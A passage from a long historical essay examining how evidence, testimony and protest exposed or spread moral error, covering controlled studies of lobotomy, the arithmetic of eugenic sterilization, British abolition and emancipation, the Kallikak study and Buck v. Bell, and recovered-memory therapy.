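The most impressive result came from West Virginia, where Freeman and his colleagues performed lobotomies on 228 patients over twelve days in the summer of 1952. A year later 85 of them were out of hospital, compared with five of 202 patients whose relatives had refused the operation. But the two groups had received very different care. The staff gave the lobotomy patients lectures on how to recover, held mass meetings with patients who had improved, coached the families, and tried to send people home within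 two weeks. Of the 135 who went home quickly, 50 were back within the year. The comparison patients got none of this, and Robin could find no information about how ill they had been.

In New York State, *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* (1951) also took its controls from patients for whom there was no permission to operate, and reported that about 37% of the lobotomized patients had left hospital. It described the two groups as closely matched, but when Robin ran the tests himself, he found that the groups differed significantly in sex, age and length of stay.

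A Columbia University team at Greystone hospital in New Jersey made a more careful comparison, giving the controls the same intensive rehabilitation as the surgical patients and even drawing blood from them to imitate the loss in surgery. At first more of the surgical patients went home, but the difference could have been due to chance, and after two to four years the researchers concluded that the groups did not differ in outcome.

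Robin's own study was larger. He used the admission registers to match each of 198 leucotomy patients at Runwell with someone of the same sex and about the same age who had entered the hospital around the same time and was still there on the day of the operation. When he could not find an exact match, he chose someone with a slightly worse outlook if possible, which favoured the operation. By the end of 1955, when the follow-up ended, 42 of the leucotomy patients and 38 of the controls had gone home and stayed out of mental hospitals. The operation had not led to earlier discharge, fewer readmissions or moves to better wards. Among people with schizophrenia, a shorter follow-up would have made the operation look successful, because more of the leucotomy patients went home at first. But more of them came back, and by the end the two groups were level.

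Robin had recommended leucotomy for a few of these patients himself. He published his results in November 1958 as *A Controlled Study of the Effects of Leucotomy*.

In Canada, McKenzie and Kaczanowski (1964), in *Prefrontal Leukotomy*, compared 183 leukotomy patients with a closely similar group who had not had the operation and found no significant difference in discharge after five years. Todkill (1999), in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, calls this finding unexpected. K. G. McKenzie was a neurosurgeon who had helped to introduce the operation in Toronto. In 1946 he had reported on his first 27 patients and regarded only four as total failures, according to TVO, an Ontario broadcaster. He made that more favourable assessment without a comparison group.

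| Study | Operated | Not operated | Out of hospital, operated against not | How similar the groups were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Progress Study*, 1951 | 254 | 100 | 37% against 2% | no permission for surgery, poorly matched |
| West Virginia, 1954 | 228 | 202 | 37% against 2% | relatives refused surgery, less care afterwards |
| West Virginia, five years on, 1955 | 71 | 71 | 31% against 52% | controls less chronically ill |
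| Columbia-Greystone, 1956 | 97 | 44 | 19% against 11% | same rehabilitation, imperfect matching |
| Robin, 1958 | 198 | 198 | 21% against 19% | matched on sex, age and length of stay |
| McKenzie and Kaczanowski, 1964 | 183 | similar group | no significant difference | closely similar |

The large benefits appear in the studies with poor comparisons. But none of the studies here assigned patients at random, and doctors may have chosen people for surgery because they were especially disturbed in a way that hospital registers did not record. Allowing for chance, Robin's numbers are compatible with anything from about six fewer permanent discharges per hundred patients to about ten more, so they rule out the effect claimed in West Virginia but not a small one.

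The best evidence also came late. American operations had peaked at about 5,000 in 1949, and the steep fall in both countries began in the mid-1950s, once hospitals could use chlorpromazine instead. Robin's paper appeared several years into the decline, the British survey a few years after that, and the Canadian study when the standard operation had nearly disappeared. The operation had lost favour among British psychiatrists mainly because of its effects on personality, and many still thought it worked. Some readers knew of the new evidence but did not change their minds. In May 1959 a medical columnist in The Spectator cited Robin's paper and still concluded that the operation's place was small but secure "until something better comes along".

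The Soviet ban on leucotomy may have been an exception, but it is hard to know how much the data mattered. According to the order, which Robin quotes, controlled checks and studies of late results had shown that leucotomy had no advantage over other methods and caused irreversible damage. This was remarkably accurate for its date, but Robin could find no details of the studies. The Soviet authorities were also enforcing Pavlov's theories in medicine at the time and had political reasons to reject a treatment popular in America.

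### What counted as getting better

Nearly all these studies measured discharge from hospital. It was an attractive endpoint because anyone could check it in a register, and leaving a crowded asylum was a real benefit to many patients. But discharge also depended on whether the hospital needed the bed and whether the family would take the person back. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose studied twenty leucotomy patients and found that only six were still in hospital after 22 months, when he would have expected about seventeen. But he warned in 1944 that a change of personality might make someone easier to live with at home without being a cure.

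Researchers who studied patients still in hospital usually measured behaviour. Robin judged it by whether a patient was in an open ward, a locked ward without a night nurse, or a locked ward with staff day and night. Patients who became quieter could move to a better ward, which Robin counted as improvement, although he knew that some grew quieter as they became more demented. Baur found that staff in Devon, too, used sedatives partly to improve behaviour on the wards and relieve the nurses.

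A surgeon who reported that a patient had become calm might have been describing damage. Researchers in 1949 found that patients improved more when surgeons had disconnected more of the prefrontal cortex, and that roughly the same cuts changed their personalities. Robin wrote that it was a matter for individual judgment whether losing all concern about the future was a recovery or an injury. One defender of psychosurgery made that judgment openly when he said that society could find room for the humblest labourer but "justifiably distrusts the mad thinker".

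In a comparison of 25 matched pairs, 44% of the lobotomized patients had markedly improved in their hospital behaviour twelve years after their operations, against 4% of the controls. But they were significantly worse at sizing up a whole situation. A hospital that recorded only behaviour would have missed this and called the operations a great success. Mehta, Vadali and colleagues (2024) report in *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* that the psychiatrist Jay Hoffman made a similar complaint in 1949. He wrote that the patients were no longer distressed but had become emotionally flat and had no initiative.

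Some early reports hardly counted harm. A British paper of 1943 stated that no patient was worse after the treatment than before, although two of the fifty in the series had died. Robin remarked that these two had presumably been "improved by death". In 1946, a colleague at Runwell listed the changes he saw after surgery, among them selfishness, apathy, tactlessness and lessening of affection. A Swedish researcher found that patients tended to deny any unpleasant change, so asking them did not always help.

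Robin and McKenzie therefore refuted the main excuse for lobotomy but did not establish that the operation was wrong. If twice as many leucotomy patients had gone home, the operation would have met the accepted standard of success and still left many of them apathetic. Nobody seems to have asked systematically whether former patients, or people like them, would have chosen the operation knowing its effects.

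### The arithmetic of sterilization

Critics of eugenic sterilization could calculate in advance how slowly it would work. Many eugenicists believed the psychologist Henry Goddard's claim that "feeble-mindedness" was a simple recessive trait. A person shows such a trait only after inheriting a copy of the gene from each parent. People with one copy are carriers and show no sign of it.

Call the gene's share of all copies in the population *q*, and the share of the normal version *p*, so that *p* + *q* = 1. If people pair up at random, a fraction *q*² have the trait, 2*pq* are carriers and *p*² have no copy. Now suppose that the state sterilizes everyone with the trait before they can have children. Only the other two groups become parents. They make up *p*² + 2*pq* of the population, which equals *p*(1 + *q*), and the gene's share among them is *pq* divided by *p*(1 + *q*), or *q*/(1 + *q*).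 Repeating this for *n* generations from a starting share *q*₀ gives

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* × *q*₀)

and the share of people with the trait is the square of that.

If one person in 100 has the trait at the start, *q*₀ is 0.1. Bringing the trait down to one in 1,000 takes about 22 generations, or roughly 600 years at 27 years to a generation. Reaching one in 10,000 takes about 90 generations, or roughly 2,400 years, and reaching one in 100,000 would take more than 8,000 years. Sterilization is slow because it misses the carriers. They hold 90% of all copies of the gene at the start and 99% when the trait is down to one in 10,000, so sterilization removes a smaller share of the copies as the trait gets rarer.

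Reginald Punnett, professor of genetics at Cambridge, published this result in the *Journal of Heredity* in 1917, using mathematics that his colleague G. H. Hardy had supplied. Punnett wanted a world without the feeble-minded and did not offer the calculation as a moral objection. He concluded that eugenicists would have to find a way to identify carriers, who made up about 18% of the population under his assumptions.

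In 1924 the statistician R. A. Fisher, a committed eugenicist, replied in *The Eugenics Review* that Punnett had drawn the wrong lesson. The same formula gives a fall from 100 people with the trait in 10,000 to about 83 in the first generation, and Fisher thought any government should be glad of that 17% reduction. He also doubted that feeble-minded people chose partners at random. If they tended to marry one another, people with the trait would carry a larger share of the genes, and the trait would decline faster at first.

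Fisher was right about the arithmetic. Punnett had calculated how long it would take to make the trait rare, while Fisher calculated how many cases would be prevented in one generation, and both are valid measures. But the 17% fall depends on the trait being common and on sterilizing everyone who has it. For a trait that affects one person in 10,000, the fall in the first generation is only 2%. If 1% of Americans had been feeble-minded in 1930, that would have been about 1.2 million people, and American surgeons sterilized 60,000 to 70,000 people in the whole history of the state programmes. Sterilizing about 5% of the 1.2 million in a single generation would have lowered the number of cases from 100 in 10,000 to about 99.

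The calculation had little effect on policy. Most American sterilizations came after Punnett's article, and the historians Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer have argued that geneticists of the period generally understood the calculation and supported sterilization anyway. Geneticists could accept slow progress, as Fisher did, and supporters who mainly wanted to cut welfare costs were not concerned with effects about two thousand years away.

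The formula also did not test the assumption that feeble-mindedness was a single recessive trait. That assumption was false, and the label often did not describe a trait at all. Maria Nordin, for example, was labelled feeble-minded in Sweden when she needed glasses. Punnett and Fisher both counted genes, and neither calculation included the effect of sterilization on someone who wanted children. A critic could win this argument and still leave people thinking that sterilization was merely inefficient.

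### Clarkson's muster rolls

Clarkson used a comparison group in the 1780s, long before most doctors did. Defenders of the slave trade called it a "nursery for seamen", meaning it trained men the navy would need in wartime. Captains had to file muster rolls showing what had happened to each crew member, because a fund for disabled sailors depended on these records. In 1787 Clarkson went through the rolls in Bristol and Liverpool.

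Clarkson calculated that of 5,000 sailors who left on slaving voyages in 1786, only 2,320 came home. Another 1,130 died, and most of the rest deserted or were discharged in the West Indies. In 1791 Wilberforce gave the House of Commons a comparison drawn from muster rolls. On 350 slave ships, 2,643 of 12,263 sailors (22%) had died in about twelve months. On 462 ships that sailed directly to the West Indies and back, 118 of 7,640 (1.5%) had died in about seven months. After allowing for the difference in voyage length, the death rate on slave ships was about eight times as high.

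Clarkson was a campaigner looking for damaging facts, but the rolls came from the shipowners' side, and later historians using the same records also found that roughly a fifth of the crews died. The figures were strong evidence against the claim about the navy. Clarkson probably put so much work into them because his audience cared more about British sailors than about Africans.

The figures measured deaths, so they could not show that the slave trade itself was wrong. A member of Parliament could accept all of them and conclude that slave ships needed better doctors. Parliament also treated the captives' deaths as a problem that better care could solve. The act of 1788 that limited crowding offered a bonus of £100 to the captain and £50 to the surgeon if no more than two in every hundred captives died on the crossing. This gave both men a reason to keep people alive, but it also counted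 a voyage as a success if 98 of every 100 captives survived to be sold.

Figures on the enslaved people themselves became available later. From the 1810s the colonies had to keep registers of slaves, which abolitionists had wanted in order to detect smuggling after the ban on the trade. The registers showed that the number of slaves in the British Caribbean was falling, from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 665,000 in 1834. Some of the decline came from owners freeing people and from the ageing of those brought from Africa. But deaths exceeded births most clearly in the colonies that grew sugar. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in the Commons after Wilberforce, used the decline in the debates before emancipation. It was much better evidence than the deaths of sailors, because it concerned the effects of slavery on the slaves and came from registers the planters had compiled themselves.

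### Sugar after emancipation

Abolitionists also predicted that free workers would grow sugar at least as well as slaves. Their reasoning resembled Adam Smith's argument in 1776 that slave labour was the most expensive kind, since someone who cannot own property has no interest but to eat as much and work as little as possible. Stanley called emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he presented the government's plan in 1833, and Drescher took the phrase as the title of his 2002 book on what followed.

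Emancipation went badly by the measure most people in Britain were watching, which was sugar output. Output fell only a little under the apprenticeship system that began in 1834, but it fell much further after full freedom in 1838. In the first years of freedom Jamaica produced about half as much sugar as in the last decade of slavery, and output also fell sharply in British Guiana and Grenada. Production was growing in Cuba and Brazil, which still had slavery. In 1846 Parliament began to phase out the duties that had kept their sugar out of Britain, so British shoppers were soon buying slave-grown sugar again. Drescher describes how confidence in the economic promise of emancipation collapsed, and defenders of slavery in the American South quoted the West Indian figures as proof that emancipation ruined a country.

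In Barbados, Antigua and Trinidad, by contrast, sugar output held steady or rose. Barbados and Antigua had very little unclaimed land, so freed people had little choice but to work on the estates. In Jamaica many could find a plot in the hills and grow their own food, and many women gave up field labour. Sugar output often fell most where freed people were best able to refuse to grow it, so the decline was partly a sign of their freedom.

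By a different measure, the emancipation experiment succeeded, because the population that had been shrinking under slavery began to grow. But London merchants and newspapers followed sugar prices far more closely than births in Jamaica.

The disappointing economic results of emancipation did not reverse the judgment that slavery was wrong. Thomas Carlyle wrote in 1849 that Black Jamaicans should have to work whether they liked it or not, but Parliament never seriously considered restoring slavery. Planters instead brought in indentured workers from India, under contracts that abolitionists attacked as a new form of slavery. The abolitionists had taken a risk by relying so heavily on a forecast about sugar, because the figures of the 1840s would have supported the slaveholders if British opinion had depended on that forecast.

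### Anderson on who interprets an experiment

In her lecture on free labour, Anderson offers a different account of what these societies were testing. She is a pragmatist philosopher, and pragmatists hold that people can improve moral principles by living according to them and seeing what happens. Following John Stuart Mill, they call such trials experiments in living. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour after slavery. Anderson argues that such an experiment is more likely to correct moral bias when everyone it affects can help design it and interpret the results.

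Planters and most British officials saw emancipation as an experiment to find out whether freed people would keep cutting cane for wages, and many white abolitionists accepted that test. The freed people had a different idea of what the experiment was about. In Jamaica, they stopped work in 1838 over wages and the rents that planters suddenly charged for the houses workers had always lived in. Thousands then left the estates and bought small plots, often with the help of Baptist missionaries. In Haiti, governments ordered people to stay on the plantations after emancipation, but large numbers moved to small farms over the following decades. In the American South, freed people refused to work in gangs under an overseer and asked for land. Most ended up as sharecroppers, with each family farming a plot by itself and giving the owner part of the crop.

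Anderson argues that in all three places this resistance led to more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted because of moral argument alone. Stanley's first plan, which included twelve years of compulsory labour, supports this claim. She also thinks that seeing freed people work for themselves partly corrected racist beliefs about them. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Freed people had much more influence over how they worked than over how the British public interpreted the results, and many readers in London took the fall in sugar production as proof of laziness.

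The word "experiment" also normally implies that people might abandon a practice if it fails, but nobody who thinks slavery is wrong would have accepted its return because of a bad harvest. Anderson's account avoids this problem if the experiment was about the terms of free labour, with slavery no longer an option. But many people in the 1830s thought emancipation was being tested, and the planters hoped it would fail.

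Her condition about who takes part is useful in cases far removed from slavery. Robin's study was a far better test of lobotomy than Moniz's, and in most respects a better test than anything in the Caribbean. But no patient at Runwell had any say in whether a quieter ward counted as an improvement, while Jamaicans who objected to being judged by how much sugar they produced could at least leave the estate.

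## Other causes, and cases where these mechanisms spread error

Hospitals had been giving up lobotomy for several years when Robin published his 1958 comparison of lobotomy patients with untreated ones. He was right about the operation, but his study cannot have started its decline. It is also unclear how much effect the slave narratives, the petitions and the photographs of the camps had, because markets, medicines and laws were changing at the same time.

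### Was slavery already failing?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that British capitalists built up Caribbean slavery and then destroyed it when it no longer suited them. He thought that the sugar islands had been in decline since American independence, and that a new class of industrialists wanted free trade and resented the planters' protected market. If he was right, the abolitionists got credit for ending a system that was already failing economically.

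Research has undermined the claim about decline. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher used trade figures to argue that the plantations were economically healthy when Parliament voted to end the slave trade. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape show how much Britain had to lose. British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wished Drescher had separated the plantations' profits more clearly from the colonies' structural defects, but judged that he had undercut a vital part of Eric Williams's thesis.

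Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden among the historians who still dissent. Petley (2012), in *Rethinking the fall of the planter class*, reports evidence that planters faced a financial crisis by 1807, especially in older colonies such as Jamaica, despite high profits in the 1790s. Both sides could be right, since an industry with good prospects can have a few bad years. Owners in newer colonies such as Trinidad were still doing well in 1833. A slump may have weakened the planters' lobby in 1807, but that is a much weaker claim than saying slavery was economically finished.

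The claim about industrial capitalism is harder to dismiss. Petley quotes the historian Howard Temperley, who thought any argument that capitalism had nothing to do with abolition must be flawed, because Britain dismantled slavery just as capitalist ideas were spreading. Industrial growth produced towns full of people who could read a newspaper and sign a petition. But many of those towns also spun slave-grown cotton, so they had economic reasons both to support and to oppose abolition.

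### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died in it, mostly from disease.

Of the stated total of 1.78% of national income a year, the navy, the courts and the diplomats account for only 0.05 percentage points, and compensation to slave-owners for another 0.09. About three-quarters of the total is business that British merchants and shippers would have had if Britain had kept trading slaves and kept its share of the sugar market, and nobody can know that amount for certain. The items in the table add up to 1.95%, and they match the stated total only without the entry for reduced exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the loss of the slave trade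 itself. Even if the estimate of lost business were halved, the cost would be about 1.1%, nearly five times the share of income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

Members of Parliament voted repeatedly on whether to keep paying for the patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study of these votes by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, which found that ideology was the main factor in members' support. The patrols freed about 150,000 people but reduced the slave trade modestly at best. The large fall came after 1850, when Brazil, under British pressure, passed a law against importing slaves.

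This is strong evidence that Britain did not abolish the trade to make money, but weaker evidence about what exposed slavery as wrong, because most of these costs came after Parliament had already decided. Kaufmann and Pape also don't think sympathy for Africans was the main motive. In their account, Protestants outside the Church of England saw the slave trade as one part of the corruption of English society, and politicians who needed their support made bargains with them.

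Economic interest could also make protest effective. Leon-Ablan, in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds that members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts. The evidence points to an economic mechanism. Presumably an owner who feared that his plantation would burn down had more reason to take the government's compensation. This finding is consistent with Anderson's theory of resistance, since she never claimed that slaveholders had to be persuaded by argument, though an owner who responded in this way had learned only that slavery was risky.

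### How easily it might not have happened

If economics did not doom slavery, the campaign against it might have failed or never started. Brown thinks small differences in circumstances could have prevented British abolition, because it depended on the quarrel with the American colonies. Slavery benefited nearly everyone in the empire except the enslaved, so politicians had little reason to raise it until British and American writers began blaming each other for it. Without that split, he thinks, slaveholders in North America and the Caribbean would have resisted any interference from London, and slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

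In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition as a model for changing a society's values, and he relies heavily on Brown. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown emphasizes the historical moment while MacAskill emphasizes the activists' choices. One of these activists, Benjamin Lay, was a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados and spent decades denouncing Quaker slaveholders. At a meeting in 1738 he ran a sword through a hollowed-out Bible and splashed his neighbours with red juice. In 1758, the year before he died, Philadelphia's Quakers agreed to discipline members who traded in slaves. Lay's choices mattered among Quakers, but no national campaign followed for another three decades, which supports Brown's emphasis on the moment.

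Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* argues that MacAskill credits moral change and neglects revolution, war and payments to buy off slave-owners. That criticism is fair, especially for the United States. Brown goes too far the other way in saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. The people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves while British troops were trying to restore slavery there, and Vermont, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had all acted against slavery by 1783, before the British campaign began. But Vermont and Massachusetts had few slaves, Pennsylvania freed only children born after its law passed, and Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802. Britain's power probably determined how far abolition spread.

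Abolition happened in a single connected wave, so nobody can compare it with an independent case. The campaigners did not think success was near. In 1824 Buxton, their leader in the Commons, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery had ended within seventy years, but it ended in fourteen.

### The drug that replaced lobotomy

Chlorpromazine, the first widely effective drug for psychosis, went on sale in the United States in 1954. In *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, Staudt, Herring and colleagues (2019) credit drugs, chlorpromazine in particular, with the eventual decline of psychosurgery. The drug was cheaper than an operation, and doctors could stop giving it if it did harm.

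The steep fall in lobotomies began around the time hospitals could get chlorpromazine, which mostly supports the view that the drug caused the decline. But American operations had peaked in 1949, five years earlier, so something else had already stopped the growth. Criticism from other doctors probably contributed. Watts, Freeman's partner, had distanced himself from the eye-socket method, and psychiatrists were reporting patients with no initiative. Chlorpromazine also played no part in the Soviet ban of December 1950, because French chemists first made the drug that same month.

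Public revulsion came too late to explain much of the decline of lobotomy. Staudt and colleagues say *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest* helped to shape attitudes, but Ken Kesey's novel came out in 1962 and the film in 1975. In *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*, López-Valdés, Arellano-Mata and colleagues (2026) date the decline to about 1960–1980 and suggest that awareness of human rights was perhaps the most important factor. That is implausible for the standard lobotomy, which most hospitals had largely abandoned by then, but more plausible for the smaller operations that protesters attacked in the 1970s.

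Chlorpromazine allowed psychiatrists to stop performing lobotomies without deciding that they had been wrong. Some early users praised the drug as a chemical substitute for lobotomy and judged it by similar signs, such as a quieter ward. Sauer, who counts technological innovation among the drivers of moral improvement, holds that such progress happens in institutions and not in individual minds. Lobotomy is a good example, because hospitals changed what they did years before most people thought the operation was wrong. Without the drug, psychiatrists would have had to give up lobotomy on the strength of Robin's data, with nothing better to offer, and the decline would probably have been much slower.

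### Genetics, contraception, welfare and law

No single new theory or practice explains the decline of eugenic sterilization. Better genetic evidence came early but had little immediate effect. In 1938 the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published a survey of 1,280 people in an institution at Colchester. He found that mental deficiency had many causes, which undermined the idea that it was a single inherited trait. American surgeons kept sterilizing people in large numbers for more than a decade afterward. In 1959 French researchers traced Down's syndrome to an extra chromosome, which most patients had not inherited, but by then many states had nearly stopped sterilizing people.

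The United States approved the birth-control pill later still, in 1960. The pill may have helped to end the remaining sterilisation programmes by giving officials another way to prevent births. But family-planning money also paid for the operations on the Relf sisters and others whom officials pressed to consent.

North Carolina's officials sterilized more people as they looked for ways to cut welfare payments. Elsewhere, hospitals had often required sterilization before releasing patients, but they had less occasion to do so once states began closing large institutions.

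Legal change mattered most when it altered procedure. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilizing habitual criminals, partly because it spared embezzlers, but the Court did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. In 1951, California's legislature gave patients better notice of sterilization and a chance to object. The historian Alexandra Minna Stern connects this reform with a sharp drop in operations there. Superintendents apparently considered fewer operations worth pursuing when they had to justify each one to someone else.

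The table places each cause before or after the main decline.

| Cause | British slave trade and slavery (ended 1807 and 1834–38) | American eugenic sterilization (declined mainly from the mid-1950s) | American lobotomy (steep fall from the mid-1950s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible atrocity | Before: *Zong* 1781, *Brookes* 1789 | Before: Nazi crimes, widely known by 1945 | No single event |
| Testimony | Before: Equiano 1789, Prince 1831 | After: Relf sisters 1973, North Carolina survivors 2002 | After: Dully 2005 |
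| Protest | Before: petitions from 1788, revolts 1791 and 1831 | Before: parents' groups from about 1950. After: civil rights lawyers 1973 | After: campaign of 1972 |
| Outcome data | Before: muster rolls 1787, slave registers from the 1810s | Before: Punnett's calculation 1917 | After: Robin 1958, McKenzie and Kaczanowski 1964 |
| Other causes | Before: American independence 1783, Reform Act 1832, compensation 1833 | Before: Penrose 1938, California's procedure 1951. After: the pill 1960 | Before: doctors' criticism in the 1940s, chlorpromazine 1954 |

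A proposed cause that preceded a practice's decline may not have contributed to it, as Punnett's calculation shows. But causes that came afterwards cannot explain the decline, which for lobotomy rules out testimony, organized protest and the best outcome data. For slavery, timing doesn't help us choose between the causes, because nearly all of them were in place beforehand. Testimony and protest probably contributed a lot to abolition in the British case, and much less to ending the other two practices.

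### Eugenics as a reform movement

People have also used all four mechanisms to spread moral error. Eugenics had societies, pamphlets, travelling exhibits and supporters who sincerely wanted to reduce suffering. Between 1910 and 1924 the Eugenics Record Office trained about 250 field workers, many of them college-educated women, to interview families about their relatives' defects. At state fairs, families competed for medals for good heredity. People who joined the movement because it seemed humane and scientific were acting much as the subscribers to the London abolition committee had.

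Its most influential data came from family studies. In *The Kallikak Family* (1912), Henry Goddard traced two lines of descent from one soldier of the American Revolution, whom he called Martin Kallikak. One line supposedly began with a feeble-minded girl in a tavern and the other with the respectable Quaker the soldier later married. Goddard reported 480 descendants of the tavern girl, of whom 143 were feeble-minded and only 46 normal. He reported that nearly all of the Quaker wife's 496 descendants were normal, so the study looked like a natural experiment with a comparison group.

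The comparison was worthless. Goddard classed the remaining 291 people in the bad line, about 61% of that line, as unknown or doubtful. His field worker often judged people by their appearance or, if they were dead, by what neighbours remembered. She knew which line each person belonged to, so her expectations could bias her judgments. Even if every diagnosis had been right, Goddard could not have separated the effects of heredity from those of poverty, because the two lines grew up in very different conditions. Much later, genealogists found that the man at the head of the bad line was not the soldier's illegitimate son.

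Eugenicists also collected testimony. E. S. Gosney, the founder of the Human Betterment Foundation, and Paul Popenoe surveyed California's programme in the 1920s and reported that most of the sterilized people and relatives they heard from were satisfied. Some surely were, particularly women who wanted no more children. But Gosney and Popenoe were promoting sterilization, and some respondents were on parole from the institution that had ordered the operation.

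In the case behind *Buck v. Bell*, a judge heard much of this evidence, but nobody seriously tested it. Virginia's institution for the "feebleminded" chose eighteen-year-old Carrie Buck to test the state's new sterilisation law. Harry Laughlin gave expert evidence about her without having met her. A social worker said that Buck's baby, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on the institution's board, and he called no witnesses. Buck's school records showed that she had been an ordinary pupil, and her daughter later made the honour roll before dying at eight. Buck said afterwards that a relative of her foster parents had raped her. The Supreme Court never heard that, and eight of its nine justices voted to uphold the law.

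### Exposés and photographs for lobotomy

Lobotomy's promoters benefited from outrage at a real atrocity. During the Second World War about 3,000 American conscientious objectors worked in mental hospitals, and many were appalled by what they saw. In May 1946 *Life* magazine published "Bedlam 1946", with photographs some of them had helped to obtain of naked patients crowded into bare rooms. The conditions were as bad as they looked and the outrage was justified, but the photographs did not show which remedy would work. Hospitals needed a cheap way to empty beds, and Freeman offered an operation that took minutes. The campaigners who exposed the hospitals mostly wanted more staff and more money, which legislators found much harder to afford than an operation.

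Freeman was good at publicizing lobotomy. He invited journalists to watch operations, and he and Watts filled their textbook with before-and-after photographs. A patient who scowled with uncombed hair in one picture smiled in a clean dress in the next. The change was often real, but grooming could produce part of it, and Freeman chose when to take each picture. Photographs also could not show whether a patient started conversations or cared about the future, and lobotomy most often damaged those abilities.

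Grateful relatives gave the most convincing testimony in favor of lobotomy. Mical Raz's *The Lobotomy Letters* (2013) draws on Walter Freeman's correspondence, in which many families thanked him. They had no reason to lie, and some had visited a violent or terrified relative on a back ward for years and now had that person at home. But families who felt betrayed had less reason to keep writing to Freeman, so his files probably made the operation look better than it was. Families also usually agreed to surgery when the patient was at their worst and likely to improve somewhat without it, and they judged the result against that period.

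### Memories that therapists helped to make

Recovered-memory therapy went wrong, although it began with a justified effort to believe victims. As late as 1975, a leading American psychiatry textbook put incest at about one case per million people. Testimony from women who had survived incest began to correct this error in the 1970s, and surveys soon showed that child sexual abuse was common.

Some therapists then went further and held that many patients had repressed all memory of abuse, and that recovering the memory would cure depression, eating disorders or anxiety. They searched for these memories using hypnosis, guided imagery and sometimes sedatives. *The Courage to Heal* (1988), a bestselling guide by Ellen Bass and Laura Davis, told readers that if they felt they had been abused, they probably had been, even if they had no memory of it. Many clients came to remember assaults in vivid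 detail. Some remembered murders by satanic cults, but police never found a body.

Families broke apart, and some people went to prison. In 1990 a California jury convicted George Franklin of murdering an eight-year-old girl in 1969, mainly because his daughter said she had recently remembered seeing it. A federal judge overturned the verdict in 1995, partly because the trial court had kept out newspaper reports from which the daughter could have learned the details. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year, after Franklin had spent more than six years in custody.

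Psychologists then tested whether ordinary people could acquire a false memory. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults short accounts of real childhood events, collected from their relatives, and one invented account of getting lost in a shopping mall. In the later interviews, six said they remembered the invented event fully or in part. Critics fairly object that some of these memories were fragments, and that getting lost is nothing like incest. The experiment shows only that suggestion from a trusted source can produce sincere false memories, but therapists had denied that this was possible.

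In *The Reality of Recovered Memories*, Elke Geraerts and colleagues (2007) provide more direct evidence from real cases. They looked for corroboration of people's memories of abuse, such as a confession or another victim of the same person. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered and 37% of those whose memories had returned unexpectedly outside therapy, but for none of the 16 people who had recovered memories in therapy. If the true rate in that last group had been 37%, the chance of finding no corroboration would have been 0.63^16, less than one in a thousand. A lack of corroboration does not prove that a memory is false, and the group was small. But the study also gives a reason not to dismiss every recovered memory, since those that returned outside therapy were corroborated almost as often as continuous ones.

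Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast (2019) surveyed 2,326 American adults. After weighting, about 4% of the population reported that in therapy they had recovered memories of abuse that they had not had before. People whose therapists had raised the possibility of repressed abuse were twenty times as likely to report recovering such memories. Some of that difference may be because therapists raised the possibility with patients who already seemed most likely to have been abused.

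### What separated correction from false alarm

Three differences recur between the cases where these mechanisms exposed error and those where they spread it: whether someone independent checked the evidence, whether opponents could argue openly, and whether the people who stood to lose got a hearing. Sincerity did not distinguish the two groups, since Prince, the grateful families of Freeman's patients and the patients in recovered-memory therapy were all, as far as anyone can tell, honest. Nor did the strength of public feeling, which was at least as great over satanic cults as over the slave trade.

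Clarkson used muster rolls that shipowners and captains had compiled, so his opponents could examine the same records. Goddard relied on his own employee's impressions. The British government asked an outsider, the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine, to examine 84 alleged cases of satanic abuse. She reported in 1994 that there was no evidence of satanic cults in any of them, although children in some cases had been abused in other ways. Such checks have to apply the same standard to everyone. Geraerts and her colleagues looked for the same corroboration in all three groups, whereas Prince had to show her scars while her former owner's friends only had to write letters.

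Open opposition helped to block some eugenic sterilization laws. Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, was British, and Britain had an active eugenics society whose members read the same science as Americans did. But when Archibald Church, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed a bill for voluntary sterilization in July 1931, the Commons rejected it by 167 votes to 89. Catholics objected on religious grounds, and many Labour members suspected that doctors would use the law mainly on the poor. Catholic opposition also helped to keep a sterilization law out of Louisiana, while neighbouring Mississippi passed one in 1928. The objectors could oppose these laws effectively without understanding genetics better than the eugenicists, because they had votes and did not share the eugenicists' assumptions.

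Opponents can help test a claim even when they are self-interested or wrong. The planters had money, lawyers and seats in Parliament, and the abolitionists' evidence became more credible because it survived their attacks. In 1992 parents whose children had accused them of abuse founded the False Memory Syndrome Foundation to argue that many such memories were false. Some of its members may have been guilty, and its name suggested a medical diagnosis that did not exist. But it brought accused families into contact with researchers, and therapists had to defend their methods in public.

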